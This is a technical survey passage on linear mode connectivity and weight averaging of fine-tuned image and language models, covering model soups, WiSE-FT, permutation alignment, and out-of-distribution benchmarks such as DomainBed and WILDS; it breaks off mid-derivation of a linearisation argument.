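# Linear mode connectivity between fine-tuned models, and when averaging their weights improves out-of-distribution generalisation

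## Fine-tuning, unseen domains and averaging weights

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks into one by taking the mean of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks must share an architecture so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Practitioners mostly average networks that were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Such networks often have *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that accuracy does not fall much along the straight line between them in weight space. The averaged network sometimes does better than any of the networks it combines on data from an unfamiliar source, such as a hospital or camera that supplied no training images. Whether it does depends on how the original networks were produced and how the new source differs from the old ones.

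### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A network is a function f(x, θ), where x is an input such as a photograph and θ is the full list of weights. Pre-training fits θ to a large general dataset, which for image models is often ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning then trains all the weights further on a smaller dataset for one problem, called the target task.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) write an image classifier as f = w ∘ φ. The featurizer φ, which is the body of the network, turns an image into a list of features, and the classifier w, which is the last layer, turns those features into a class. Since the target task seldom has the same classes as the pre-training data, fine-tuning usually starts with a new classifier on top of the pre-trained featurizer. If the new classifier has random weights, its early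 errors feed back into the featurizer and can distort features that were already useful. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (*Model Ratatouille*, 2023) therefore recommend first training the classifier with the featurizer frozen, which is called linear probing, and then fine-tuning both together. Linear probing also gives several fine-tuning runs the same classifier to start from.

The result of each fine-tuning run depends on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). It also depends on chance, such as the order of the training examples. Engineers usually launch many runs, keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-back validation data, and discard the rest. A model soup instead averages the weights of several runs, including some that would have been discarded.

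### Why a tuned model fails on a new domain

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average error on the training examples. The model can rely on any pattern that reduces this error, including one that holds only where the examples came from. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial recognition service that identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99 per cent confidence but missed cows on a beach.

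Beery and her co-authors then measured the effect with photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. They used 20 locations in the American Southwest, ten for training, one for validation and nine for testing. A classifier pre-trained on ImageNet erred on 19 per cent of the animal photographs from locations it had seen and on 41 per cent from new ones. The species were much the same in both, so they probably do not explain the gap. Background explains only part of it. Cropping each photograph to the animal, which still keeps the local light and camera angle, lowered the error rates to 8 and 20 per cent, but the relative increase was if anything larger.

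Each camera location is a *domain*, one source of data for a task. Data from the training domains is in-distribution (ID), and data from any other domain is out-of-distribution (OOD).

### The test beds

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the benchmark used to compare most of the averaging methods. Two of its seven datasets consist of altered handwritten digits, and the averaging papers report mainly on the other five, which consist of real images. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained on held-out domains with plain fine-tuning of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from ImageNet weights.

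| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5 |
| TerraIncognita | four camera-trap locations | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2 |

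Experimenters train on all domains but one, test on the remaining domain, and repeat this until each domain has been the test domain. They set aside 20 per cent of the images in each domain for validation and draw 20 hyperparameter settings at random. The averaging papers then select the model with the best accuracy on the pooled validation images of the training domains, without using the test domain.

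That restriction lowers accuracy. On TerraIncognita, the accuracy of plain fine-tuning rose from 47.2 to 52.7 per cent when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed themselves to select on images from the test location, so selecting on ID validation data had missed better models among the runs. In DomainBed, none of eight algorithms designed for unseen domains or related problems beat plain ERM by more than one point on average.

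TerraIncognita is a subset of the camera-trap collection described above, with four locations and ten classes. *WildIng* (2026), which tests animal recognition across regions, still uses the collection. The difficulties it lists include poor light at night, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal, and animals so close to the lens that perspective distorts them.

Three more datasets come from a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled from shifts that arise in actual use.

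- **iWildCam** has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps in several countries, with 182 classes, one of which is "empty". The training set covers 243 cameras and the test set 48 others. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each class and then counts every class equally, so that rare species matter. It fell from 47.0 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones.
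- **Camelyon17** consists of small square patches, 96 pixels a side, cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes at five Dutch hospitals. The model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies OOD validation data, and the fifth, whose slides looked the most distinctive, is the test. Accuracy was 93.2 per cent on the training hospitals and 70.3 per cent on the fifth. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work names this as the main source of variation.
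- **RxRx1** has microscope images of human cells from 51 experimental batches. The task is to tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Accuracy on the test batches was 39.8 per cent when training included some images from them and 29.9 per cent when it did not.

The iWildCam and RxRx1 baselines started from ImageNet weights. Koh and colleagues trained the Camelyon17 baseline from scratch, so its results measure how hard the shift is but not how well a fine-tuned model performs under it.

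The last test bed uses the same classes but different images. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tune on ImageNet and test on five variants: ImageNetV2 (a fresh collection made by the original procedure), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them). They often report the mean over the five.

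### Four ways to average

**Along one run.** Let θ_t be the weights after step t of training. Averaging from step s to step T gives

θ_avg = (θ_s + θ_{s+1} + … + θ_T) / (T − s + 1).

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces weight averaging to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Its best-known form in deep learning is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), from *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), which adds almost no computation to training. *SWAD* (2021) adapted SWA to unseen domains, on the view that averaged weights lie in flat regions of weight space, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss (the error measure that training lowers). The variants differ mainly in which checkpoints, or saved states of the network, they average. SWAD uses signs of overfitting to set where averaging starts and stops, which adds three hyperparameters.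 The simpler moving average (MA) includes every checkpoint from the hundredth batch of training data to the end of training.

**Over separate runs.** Start M fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained weights θ₀, each with its own hyperparameters h_m, and call the results θ_m = FineTune(θ₀, h_m). A model soup is the mean over some set S of these runs:

θ_soup = (1/|S|) Σ_{m∈S} θ_m,

where |S| is the number of models in the set. A uniform soup takes them all, and one bad run can spoil it. A greedy soup picks its members. It ranks the models by ID validation accuracy and begins with the best. It then tries each of the others in order, and keeps a newcomer if the average that includes it scores at least as well on the validation data as the average without it. On that data, then, the greedy soup can never do worse than the best single model. It can be choosy: from 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP,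 a model pre-trained on pairs of images and captions, the greedy soup of Wortsman and colleagues kept five.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, arrived at nearly the same procedure, which they call DiWA, for a different reason. Wortsman's group wanted an alternative to picking one model from a hyperparameter search. Ramé's group averaged separate runs because such runs differ more from one another than checkpoints of a single run do. They kept the hyperparameters within a mild range so that the runs would not drift too far apart to average.

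**With the pre-trained weights.** One of the averaged models can be the starting point itself. WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), takes θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and forms

θ_α = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁, with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 0 this is the pre-trained model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The starting model needs a working classifier for the target task. CLIP can build one from the class names without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means here. For models without that ability, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a linear-probed model as the starting model, with α = 0.5 by default. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to language models, but its coefficient multiplies the pre-trained weights, so a higher value gives a model closer to the pre-trained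 one.

**Over models first tuned on other tasks.** Here the runs no longer share an identical start. Model ratatouille, the method of Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, first fine-tunes copies of the pre-trained model on different auxiliary tasks, which gives featurizers φ₀, …, φ_{M−1}. Each then receives the same classifier w_lp, a linear probe of the original pre-trained model on the target task. Every pair (w_lp, φ_i) goes through its own fine-tuning on the target task and ends at weights θ_i. The final model is

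θ = Σ λ_i θ_i,

with all λ_i equal to 1/M in the uniform version. The greedy version follows the rule given above, although the paper's own sentence about it reverses the condition by a slip. An older relative, called fusing, averages the auxiliary models *before* the target task and fine-tunes once from the result.

### One network or many

A prediction ensemble uses the same trained models and averages their outputs in place of their weights:

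f_ens(x) = (1/M) Σ f(x, θ_m), against f_avg(x) = f(x, (1/M) Σ θ_m).

Training takes the same compute for an ensemble as for a weight average. At prediction time, the ensemble must hold M networks in memory and run each on every input, so 20 models need 20 times the memory and compute of one. The weight average is a single network, so its memory and compute don't grow with the number of models averaged.

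Averaging two models' weights does not always give the same function as ensembling them. For example, in a toy network with two weights, f(x) = a·b·x, the settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both compute f(x) = x, and so does their ensemble. But their weight average has a = b = 0 and outputs zero for every input. Weight averaging, which takes less compute than ensembling, is therefore only useful when something keeps the averaged models compatible.

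### The argument for averaging

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues analyse when averaging should help on an unseen domain by splitting a model's expected error there into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in the mean prediction over many possible training runs. Variance is the scatter of single runs around that mean. To give an idea of the size of the variance, ten runs of the Camelyon17 baseline that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points in accuracy on the fifth hospital. Ramé and colleagues' argument needs four premises.

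1. **The models are connected.** Accuracy holds up along the straight lines between them, so that their average is a working network at all.
2. **The average behaves like an ensemble.** Its outputs stay close to the mean of the members' outputs. Mathematically the difference shrinks with the square of the members' distance from their mean in weight space, a closeness that the authors call locality.
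3. **An ensemble lowers variance.** With M models whose errors are unrelated, the variance falls to 1/M of its former size. With M models that all predict the same thing it does not fall at all, so the gain depends on model diversity.
4. **Variance is a large part of the error on the unseen domain.** Averaging leaves bias where it was. If every run has learned that animals on sand are not cows, the average of the runs will miss the cow on the beach as well.

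## What linear mode connectivity means and how it is measured

The argument for averaging begins with the premise that accuracy holds up along the straight line between two models. To check this, researchers take trained networks with weights θ_a and θ_b and build the networks that lie between them:

θ_λ = (1 − λ) θ_a + λ θ_b, with λ between 0 and 1.

Linear interpolation between two networks' weights gives the first network at λ = 0, the second at λ = 1, and their plain average at λ = 1/2. Researchers measure the error or loss at several values of λ and look for a bump, called a barrier. If there is none, the two networks are linearly mode connected ("mode" means a well-trained setting of the weights). Papers differ on how large a barrier has to be to count and on the level from which it is measured.

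### Competing tests

The usual starting point is the work of Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of one network on the same examples in different random orders. Their barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends:

barrier = max_λ E(θ_λ) − ½ [E(θ_a) + E(θ_b)].

They treated anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier, to allow for noise.

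Many later papers compare each point on the line with the value one would get by blending the losses of the ends in the same proportion:

barrier = max_λ { L(θ_λ) − [(1 − λ) L(θ_a) + λ L(θ_b)] }.

In the paper on model ratatouille, Ramé and colleagues make this comparison with accuracy in place of loss. For every λ they require

acc(θ_λ) ≳ (1 − λ) acc(θ_a) + λ acc(θ_b),

where ≳ means "at least about". They call this stricter than the test of Frankle's group, which they describe as allowing a 2 per cent rise in error over the *worse* end. That description is wrong, since Frankle and her co-authors measured from the mean.

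If both models perform equally well, all these reference levels are the same and only the tolerance differs. But suppose one model has 60 per cent accuracy on an unseen domain and the other has 70. The mean of the two accuracies is 65, so a weight-averaged model that scores 66 passes the strict test at the midpoint. It is still four points worse than the better model, so anyone who could identify that model would do better to keep it. Connectivity therefore doesn't imply that averaging improves on the better model. The table varies the accuracy at the midpoint and keeps the ends at 60 and 70.

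| Accuracy at midpoint (%) | At least the blended accuracy (65) | Within 2 points of the mean (63) | Within 2 points of the worse end (58) | Better than both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | no | no | no | no |
| 59 | no | no | yes | no |
| 64 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 66 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The column for the mean applies the 2-point tolerance only at the midpoint. The full formula of Frankle and her co-authors uses the highest error anywhere on the line, including the ends. The weaker model's error of 40 per cent is 5 points above the mean of 35, so this pair fails however accurate the averaged model is. This matters for a hyperparameter search, where models often differ in accuracy, but hardly matters for runs that differ only in the order of the data, which end up about equally accurate. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) avoids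 the problem by defining the barrier only for networks with about the same loss. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) makes comparable losses a condition of connectivity.

Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Layer-Wise Linear Mode Connectivity* that two bad models can also pass any of these tests. For example, two untrained networks that guess at random will usually have no accuracy barrier between them.

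### The smallest case of failure

Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

has two hidden units and computes f(x) = x. Its input weights are 1 and −1, and its output weights are also 1 and −1. Now swap the two hidden units. The input weights become −1 and 1, the output weights become −1 and 1, and the network still computes x. But the average of the two networks has four weights of zero, and it outputs zero for every input.

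On the way from one network to the other, each weight is 1 − 2λ times its original value. The factor enters once through the input weights and once through the output weights, so

f(x, θ_λ) = (1 − 2λ)² x.

The output shrinks to x/4 at λ = 1/4, vanishes at the midpoint and then grows back.

Whether this counts as a barrier depends on the task. If the network has to reproduce x and the loss is the squared error, the loss rises all the way to the midpoint. If it only has to tell positive inputs from negative ones, the output has the correct sign, and accuracy is perfect, at every λ except 1/2. Frankle's group tried 30 evenly spaced values of λ. If those values run from 0 to 1 inclusive, they skip the midpoint, and accuracy would be perfect at all of them. Twenty-five values would include the midpoint and show the drop in accuracy.

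### What the verdict depends on

Real networks can also have a barrier in loss but almost none in accuracy. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of very wide image classifiers from different random weights and averaged them. The averaged networks were about as accurate as the originals, but their loss was clearly higher. Their outputs were too small, which made them underconfident without changing which class scored highest. After Ito's group fitted a single scaling factor for the outputs on 20 per cent of the test images, the loss barrier on the other 80 per cent was close to zero.

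Loss and accuracy can also disagree in the other direction. Ainsworth's group merged two networks trained on different datasets, and the merged network had a lower test loss than either but no higher accuracy. The size of a loss barrier is also hard to interpret by itself. As *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) notes, a loss barrier has no upper limit, whereas an accuracy barrier can be defined to stay between 0 and 1.

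The measured barrier also depends on which data is used. Frankle and colleagues found nearly the same barrier in training error and test error for their three smaller networks. For ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two larger image networks trained on ImageNet, the barrier was slightly higher in training error, so some pairs passed on test images but failed on training images. Similarly, accuracy that stays flat along the line on ID validation data may drop on a new domain. Ramé and his co-authors therefore plot accuracy on the held-out domain. They also checked ID data, and for OfficeHome accuracy did not drop along the line on either. An engineer without labelled images from the new domain can run only the ID check.

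The measured barrier also depends on how many values of λ researchers test, since each extra value can raise the maximum but never lower it. Adilova's group mostly tested only the midpoint. They note that the curves in published experiments look smooth, though nobody has proved that they must be. The worst point can also be away from the middle. When Theus and colleagues interpolated between two networks of different widths, the loss rose near the smaller one.

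When two models are averaged with equal weight, only the midpoint of the line between them matters. With three models, the average lies inside a triangle whose sides are the lines between pairs. Pairwise tests cover only the sides, so the averaged model must be tested directly.

### Reordering neurons

The swap in the two-unit network works in any network with hidden layers. Let W_ℓ and b_ℓ be the weights and offsets of layer ℓ, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Replacing

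W_ℓ with P W_ℓ, b_ℓ with P b_ℓ, and W_{ℓ+1} with W_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ

changes the order of the neurons in layer ℓ and leaves the function as it was. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55,109 such rearrangements of a ResNet-50. Two networks that start from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same one.

According to *REPAIR* (2022), Entezari and co-authors conjectured in 2021 that almost all solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training algorithm) finds for a sufficiently wide network can have their neurons reordered so that the barriers between them disappear. Ainsworth's group tested this with three ways of pairing neurons. One pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, another pairs neurons with similar weights, and the third learns an order that lowers the loss at the midpoint. In the two-unit example, pairing by weights undoes the swap.

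Their method removed the barrier between two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. But for ResNet-20 it worked only when they made each layer 32 times wider, and on ImageNet a barrier remained. They also constructed by hand a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. This does not refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD finds, but it means that connectivity depends on how a network was trained as well as on its architecture.

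*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024) proves that two sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, trained independently with SGD, are very likely to be linearly connected after their neurons are reordered. Averaging many models requires each network to have a single ordering that works with all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this strong property from a weaker one, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering.

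So far, reordering neurons has done more to prevent damage from averaging than to improve models. *REPAIR* describes a "variance collapse" in averaged networks, where neurons' activity varies less with the input in deeper layers, until it is nearly constant. Ramé and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that reordering had not yet made models more accurate.

### Curved paths and convexity

Mode connectivity in general allows the path between networks to curve. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) reported in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* that simple curves connect trained networks, with nearly constant accuracy along each curve. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) extended these curves to low-loss regions of several dimensions in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*.

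A low-loss curved path between two models does not guarantee that their average has low loss. Adilova et al. use a toy network with two weights and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The loss is zero at (2, ½), at (½, 2), and at every point on the hyperbola between them. Their average, (1.25, 1.25), lies off the hyperbola and has a loss of about 0.32.

Sometimes not even a curved path can join two minima without the loss rising. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on separate branches of the hyperbola, so every path between them crosses a region of higher loss. Reordering can't help here, because there is only one hidden unit. For linear networks with at least two hidden units and invertible weights, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that any two minima can be joined by a path of zero loss after a suitable reordering.

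The early evidence for curved paths is weaker than its reputation suggests. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found a bug in the training script of Garipov's group that restricted the method to networks close to each other. The two ImageNet networks in the Garipov paper were also fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Tian's group then ran a rival method from 2018 four times on CIFAR-10. The highest training loss on its paths ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network and 0.01 for a well-trained one. Their own algorithm repeatedly moves the weights a little way towards the other network, restores the variance of each layer and retrains briefly. It found low-loss paths consistently and for more architectures. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted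 it to an image generator and a small version of CLIP. Because every point on such a path has been trained individually, the path reveals little about what plain averaging would do.

Convexity is a much stronger property than linear connectivity. A loss is convex over a region if, between *any* two points there, it never rises above the linear interpolation of the losses at those points. A zero barrier shows this for only one pair of points. For example, suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points along a line are 1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. There is no barrier between the two ends, but there is a barrier of 0.2 between the second and fourth points.

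### One layer at a time

Adilova and colleagues asked which part of a network causes the barrier. They took one of two trained networks and replaced the weights of only one layer with the average of that layer's weights in both. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging any single layer produced no barrier at the midpoint, although averaging the whole networks did. This held whether the two networks differed in their initial weights, in the order of their data or in the data itself. The results were mostly the same for a small language model.

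They then averaged more and more layers, starting once from the input side and once from the output side. In both directions, they could average several layers without producing the barrier, which appeared when they included the middle layers.

The toy loss (1 − w₁w₂)² suggests why layers behave differently when averaged one at a time. With w₁ fixed, the loss is a parabola in w₂, so it is convex. It can be non-convex only when both weights change. Starting from (½, 2), averaging only the second weight with that of (2, ½) gives (½, 1.25) and a loss of 0.14, less than half the loss of the full average. But convexity does not guarantee a low loss. Averaging only the first weight gives (1.25, 2) and a loss of 2.25, because the other end of that line, (2, 2), is not a trained network.

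Tian's group use layer-wise connectivity by moving one layer at a time towards the other network. Weight averaging moves all the layers together, so it requires more than layer-wise connectivity.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) introduced a different property, layerwise linear feature connectivity. Two networks have this property when each layer's outputs (its features) in the weight-averaged network are the average of that layer's outputs in the two networks. This is close to the premise that a weight average behaves like an ensemble.

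### Models without a shared start

Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained network usually need no reordering of their neurons to be linearly connected. For networks trained separately from scratch, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically fails on the raw weights but often appears after accounting for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged.

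Extremely wide networks are an exception. Ito and colleagues widened VGG-11, an older image network, 16 times and ResNet-20 32 times, then averaged independently trained pairs on CIFAR-10 without any reordering. Accuracy at the midpoint was 1.3 points below the mean of the ends for VGG-11 and 2.7 points below it for ResNet-20, which would still fail a 2-point test. With reordering by weights, the losses were larger, at 7.0 and 5.1 points. To explain the result without reordering, they propose that layer ℓ of the averaged network outputs roughly (1/2)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' outputs at that layer, which is what an ensemble would produce apart from the scale. The effect depends on training that leaves the weight matrices with a simple, low-rank structure, and it disappeared when they weakened the penalty on large weights.

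Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, have more symmetries than the order of their neurons. Their attention layers decide how much each part of the input should draw on each other part. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and the order of the heads is arbitrary. Within one head, the score between inputs x_i and x_j depends on two weight matrices only through the product

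x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ.

For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ, and M cancels out of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. One can change the value and output matrices in each head in the same way and, in a suitably rewritten transformer, also rotate the residual stream that runs through all the layers.

Theus and his co-authors learned reorderings and a rotation of this kind by minimising the loss between two small transformers. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, added the symmetries inside the heads and adjusted both networks at once, whereas earlier methods adjusted only one. The table gives the loss barriers before and after adjustment.

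| Networks | Source | No alignment | Matching by weights | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, books | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformer, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language model, 160 million weights | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
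| Pythia language model, 1 billion weights | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The large image transformer's accuracy stayed above 69 per cent along the whole line. Li and Shen call a loss increase of 0.18 "near-zero", but it multiplies a language model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, by about 1.2. Size alone does not determine the barrier, which stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size.

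Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, obtained more negative results. They first worked out how the symmetries depend on the way a transformer encodes each word's position. In rotary encoding, now common in language models, a rotation R sits between the two matrices, so the score becomes x_i W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ. Only matrices M that commute with R still cancel, which leaves far fewer ways to align two heads.

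The researchers gave parts of a network new random weights, retrained only those parts several times, and aligned the resulting networks by their weights. The networks were connected when the retrained part was the first attention layer or all the attention layers. When the entire network was retrained, they were connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large collections of text, a barrier remained for every order of heads the researchers tried.

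These failures may be partly due to the alignment method. Li and Shen also found that matching by weights barely reduced the barrier on ImageNet, while learning the alignment from data removed most of it. As Tran's group acknowledge, nobody can verify that a given alignment is the best one, so a remaining barrier does not prove that the two networks cannot be connected.

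## Why a shared pre-trained start keeps models connected

The main evidence that fine-tuned models are connected comes from Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They compared pairs of ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights with pairs trained from random weights. Three of the four tasks used images from DomainNet: photos, clip art and quick drawings. The fourth used chest X-rays from CheXpert, in which the network had to detect five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. Each task had 50,000 training images, and the test images came from the same source as the training images.

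### Fine-tuned pairs and pairs trained from scratch

Neyshabur and colleagues generally found no barrier along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, and some points on that line did slightly better than either network. They found a clear barrier between two networks trained from random weights.

The second kind of pair lacked both pre-training and a common starting point. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained further pairs on DomainNet from identical random weights. The barriers were slightly smaller but still large, so a common start is not enough. Pre-training is not enough either, since Li and Shen measured large barriers between separately trained transformers until they aligned the models. To stay connected, models need to start from the same pre-trained weights.

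The chest X-ray curves are harder to interpret because the networks overfitted, performing best partway through training and then getting worse. Neyshabur's group therefore used both the best and the last checkpoint of each run. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. With either checkpoint, AUC dropped between runs trained from scratch but not between fine-tuned runs. It even dropped slightly between the best and last checkpoints of a single run from scratch, but not within a fine-tuned run. At the end of training, the fine-tuned networks had a higher AUC than those trained from scratch, but also a higher test loss. The control with identical random weights covered only DomainNet, and none of the X-ray curves used images from an unfamiliar source.

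DomainNet provides some evidence from unseen domains. Because its domains share the same classes, Neyshabur's group could interpolate between networks fine-tuned on different domains. In two of their five pairings, neither network had trained on the test domain. For example, they interpolated between a network fine-tuned on quick drawings and one fine-tuned on clip art, and tested the results on photos. They report that accuracy rose in the middle of the line between the two networks.

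*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for very small training sets, with CLIP fine-tuned using SGD on a single image per class and different images in each run. On satellite photographs and pictures of pets, the loss stayed low along the lines between the runs' weights.

Neyshabur's group also measured how far apart the networks were in weight space.

| Images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from random weights | Fine-tuned network to pre-trained weights |
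|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

If both fine-tuned networks moved equally far from the pre-trained weights, these distances also give the angle between the directions they moved in. The angle is about 70 degrees for the three DomainNet tasks and 50 degrees for the X-rays, whereas two unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart. The runs therefore made some of the same changes, which averaging preserves.

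The fine-tuned networks also had more similar features than networks trained from random weights. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this similarity, with a score near 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that match up to rotation and scale. On X-rays, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.67 after the first layer and 0.16 after the last block, while two networks trained from random weights scored 0.002 and 0.04.

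The fine-tuned networks were still far from identical. On clip art, both misclassified 3,165 test images, and another 1,203 were misclassified by only one. For the pair trained from random weights, the numbers were 5,359 and 1,631. The fine-tuned networks made fewer errors, but a larger share of the images they got wrong were misclassified by only one network.

### How late the runs have to split

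Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pre-trained model share a long period of training before they separate. Frankle and colleagues varied the length of this shared period. They trained a network from scratch for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random image augmentations.

With k = 0, the error along the line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, which classified handwritten digits. The barrier shrank as k grew. On CIFAR-10, it fell below 2 percentage points when the copies split after 3 per cent of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5 per cent for VGG-16. On ImageNet, the split had to come later, at 20 per cent for ResNet-50 and 16 per cent for Inception-v3.

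A late split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain the result. Frankle's group tested this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by restarting the learning-rate schedule at the split and giving the copies a full-length training run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so they depended on the state the network had reached at the split rather than on how much training followed.

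These copies kept training on the same task, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the task at the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied both cases in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, so any difference at the end came from that change.

In a randomly initialised ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the trained copies. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

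Pre-trained networks withstood much larger changes, but how much larger depended on the task. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was more stable than one trained in the opposite order. For these image networks, longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable.

Longer pre-training did not consistently make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained version produced the largest barriers. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on school mathematics problems, it could also become less stable with longer pre-training. They suspect that models become brittle when they fit their pre-training data too closely. Even ordinary training noise can leave BERT models disconnected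 after fine-tuning.

### Short distances and nearly linear networks

The simplest explanation for connectivity is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way. The toy loss (1 − w₁w₂)² shows why this helps. Take two solutions that mirror each other, (s, 1/s) and (1/s, s), and call the distance between them d. The loss at their average is

d⁴ / 64.

Halving the distance therefore makes the loss 16 times smaller.

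The DomainNet distances fit this explanation, since the pairs from random weights were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned pairs. The X-ray distances fit it poorly, since the unconnected X-ray pair was only about a quarter further apart than the connected X-ray pair, and less than a fifth further apart than the connected pair for quick drawings. Kwok's group found that larger distances went with higher barriers in small image networks, but found little or no such relation in fine-tuned language models. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) also reports simple networks that are linearly connected even though their weights are nearly at right angles. Distance matters, but its effect also depends on direction.

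A second explanation is that the network is almost linear in its weights over the distance that fine-tuning covers. For a small change Δ to the pre-trained weights θ₀,

f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · Δ,

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If this were exact, the output at any point on the line between two fine-tuned models would be the same blend of their outputs:

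f(x, θ_λ) = (1 − λ) f(x, θ_a) + λ f(x, θ_b).

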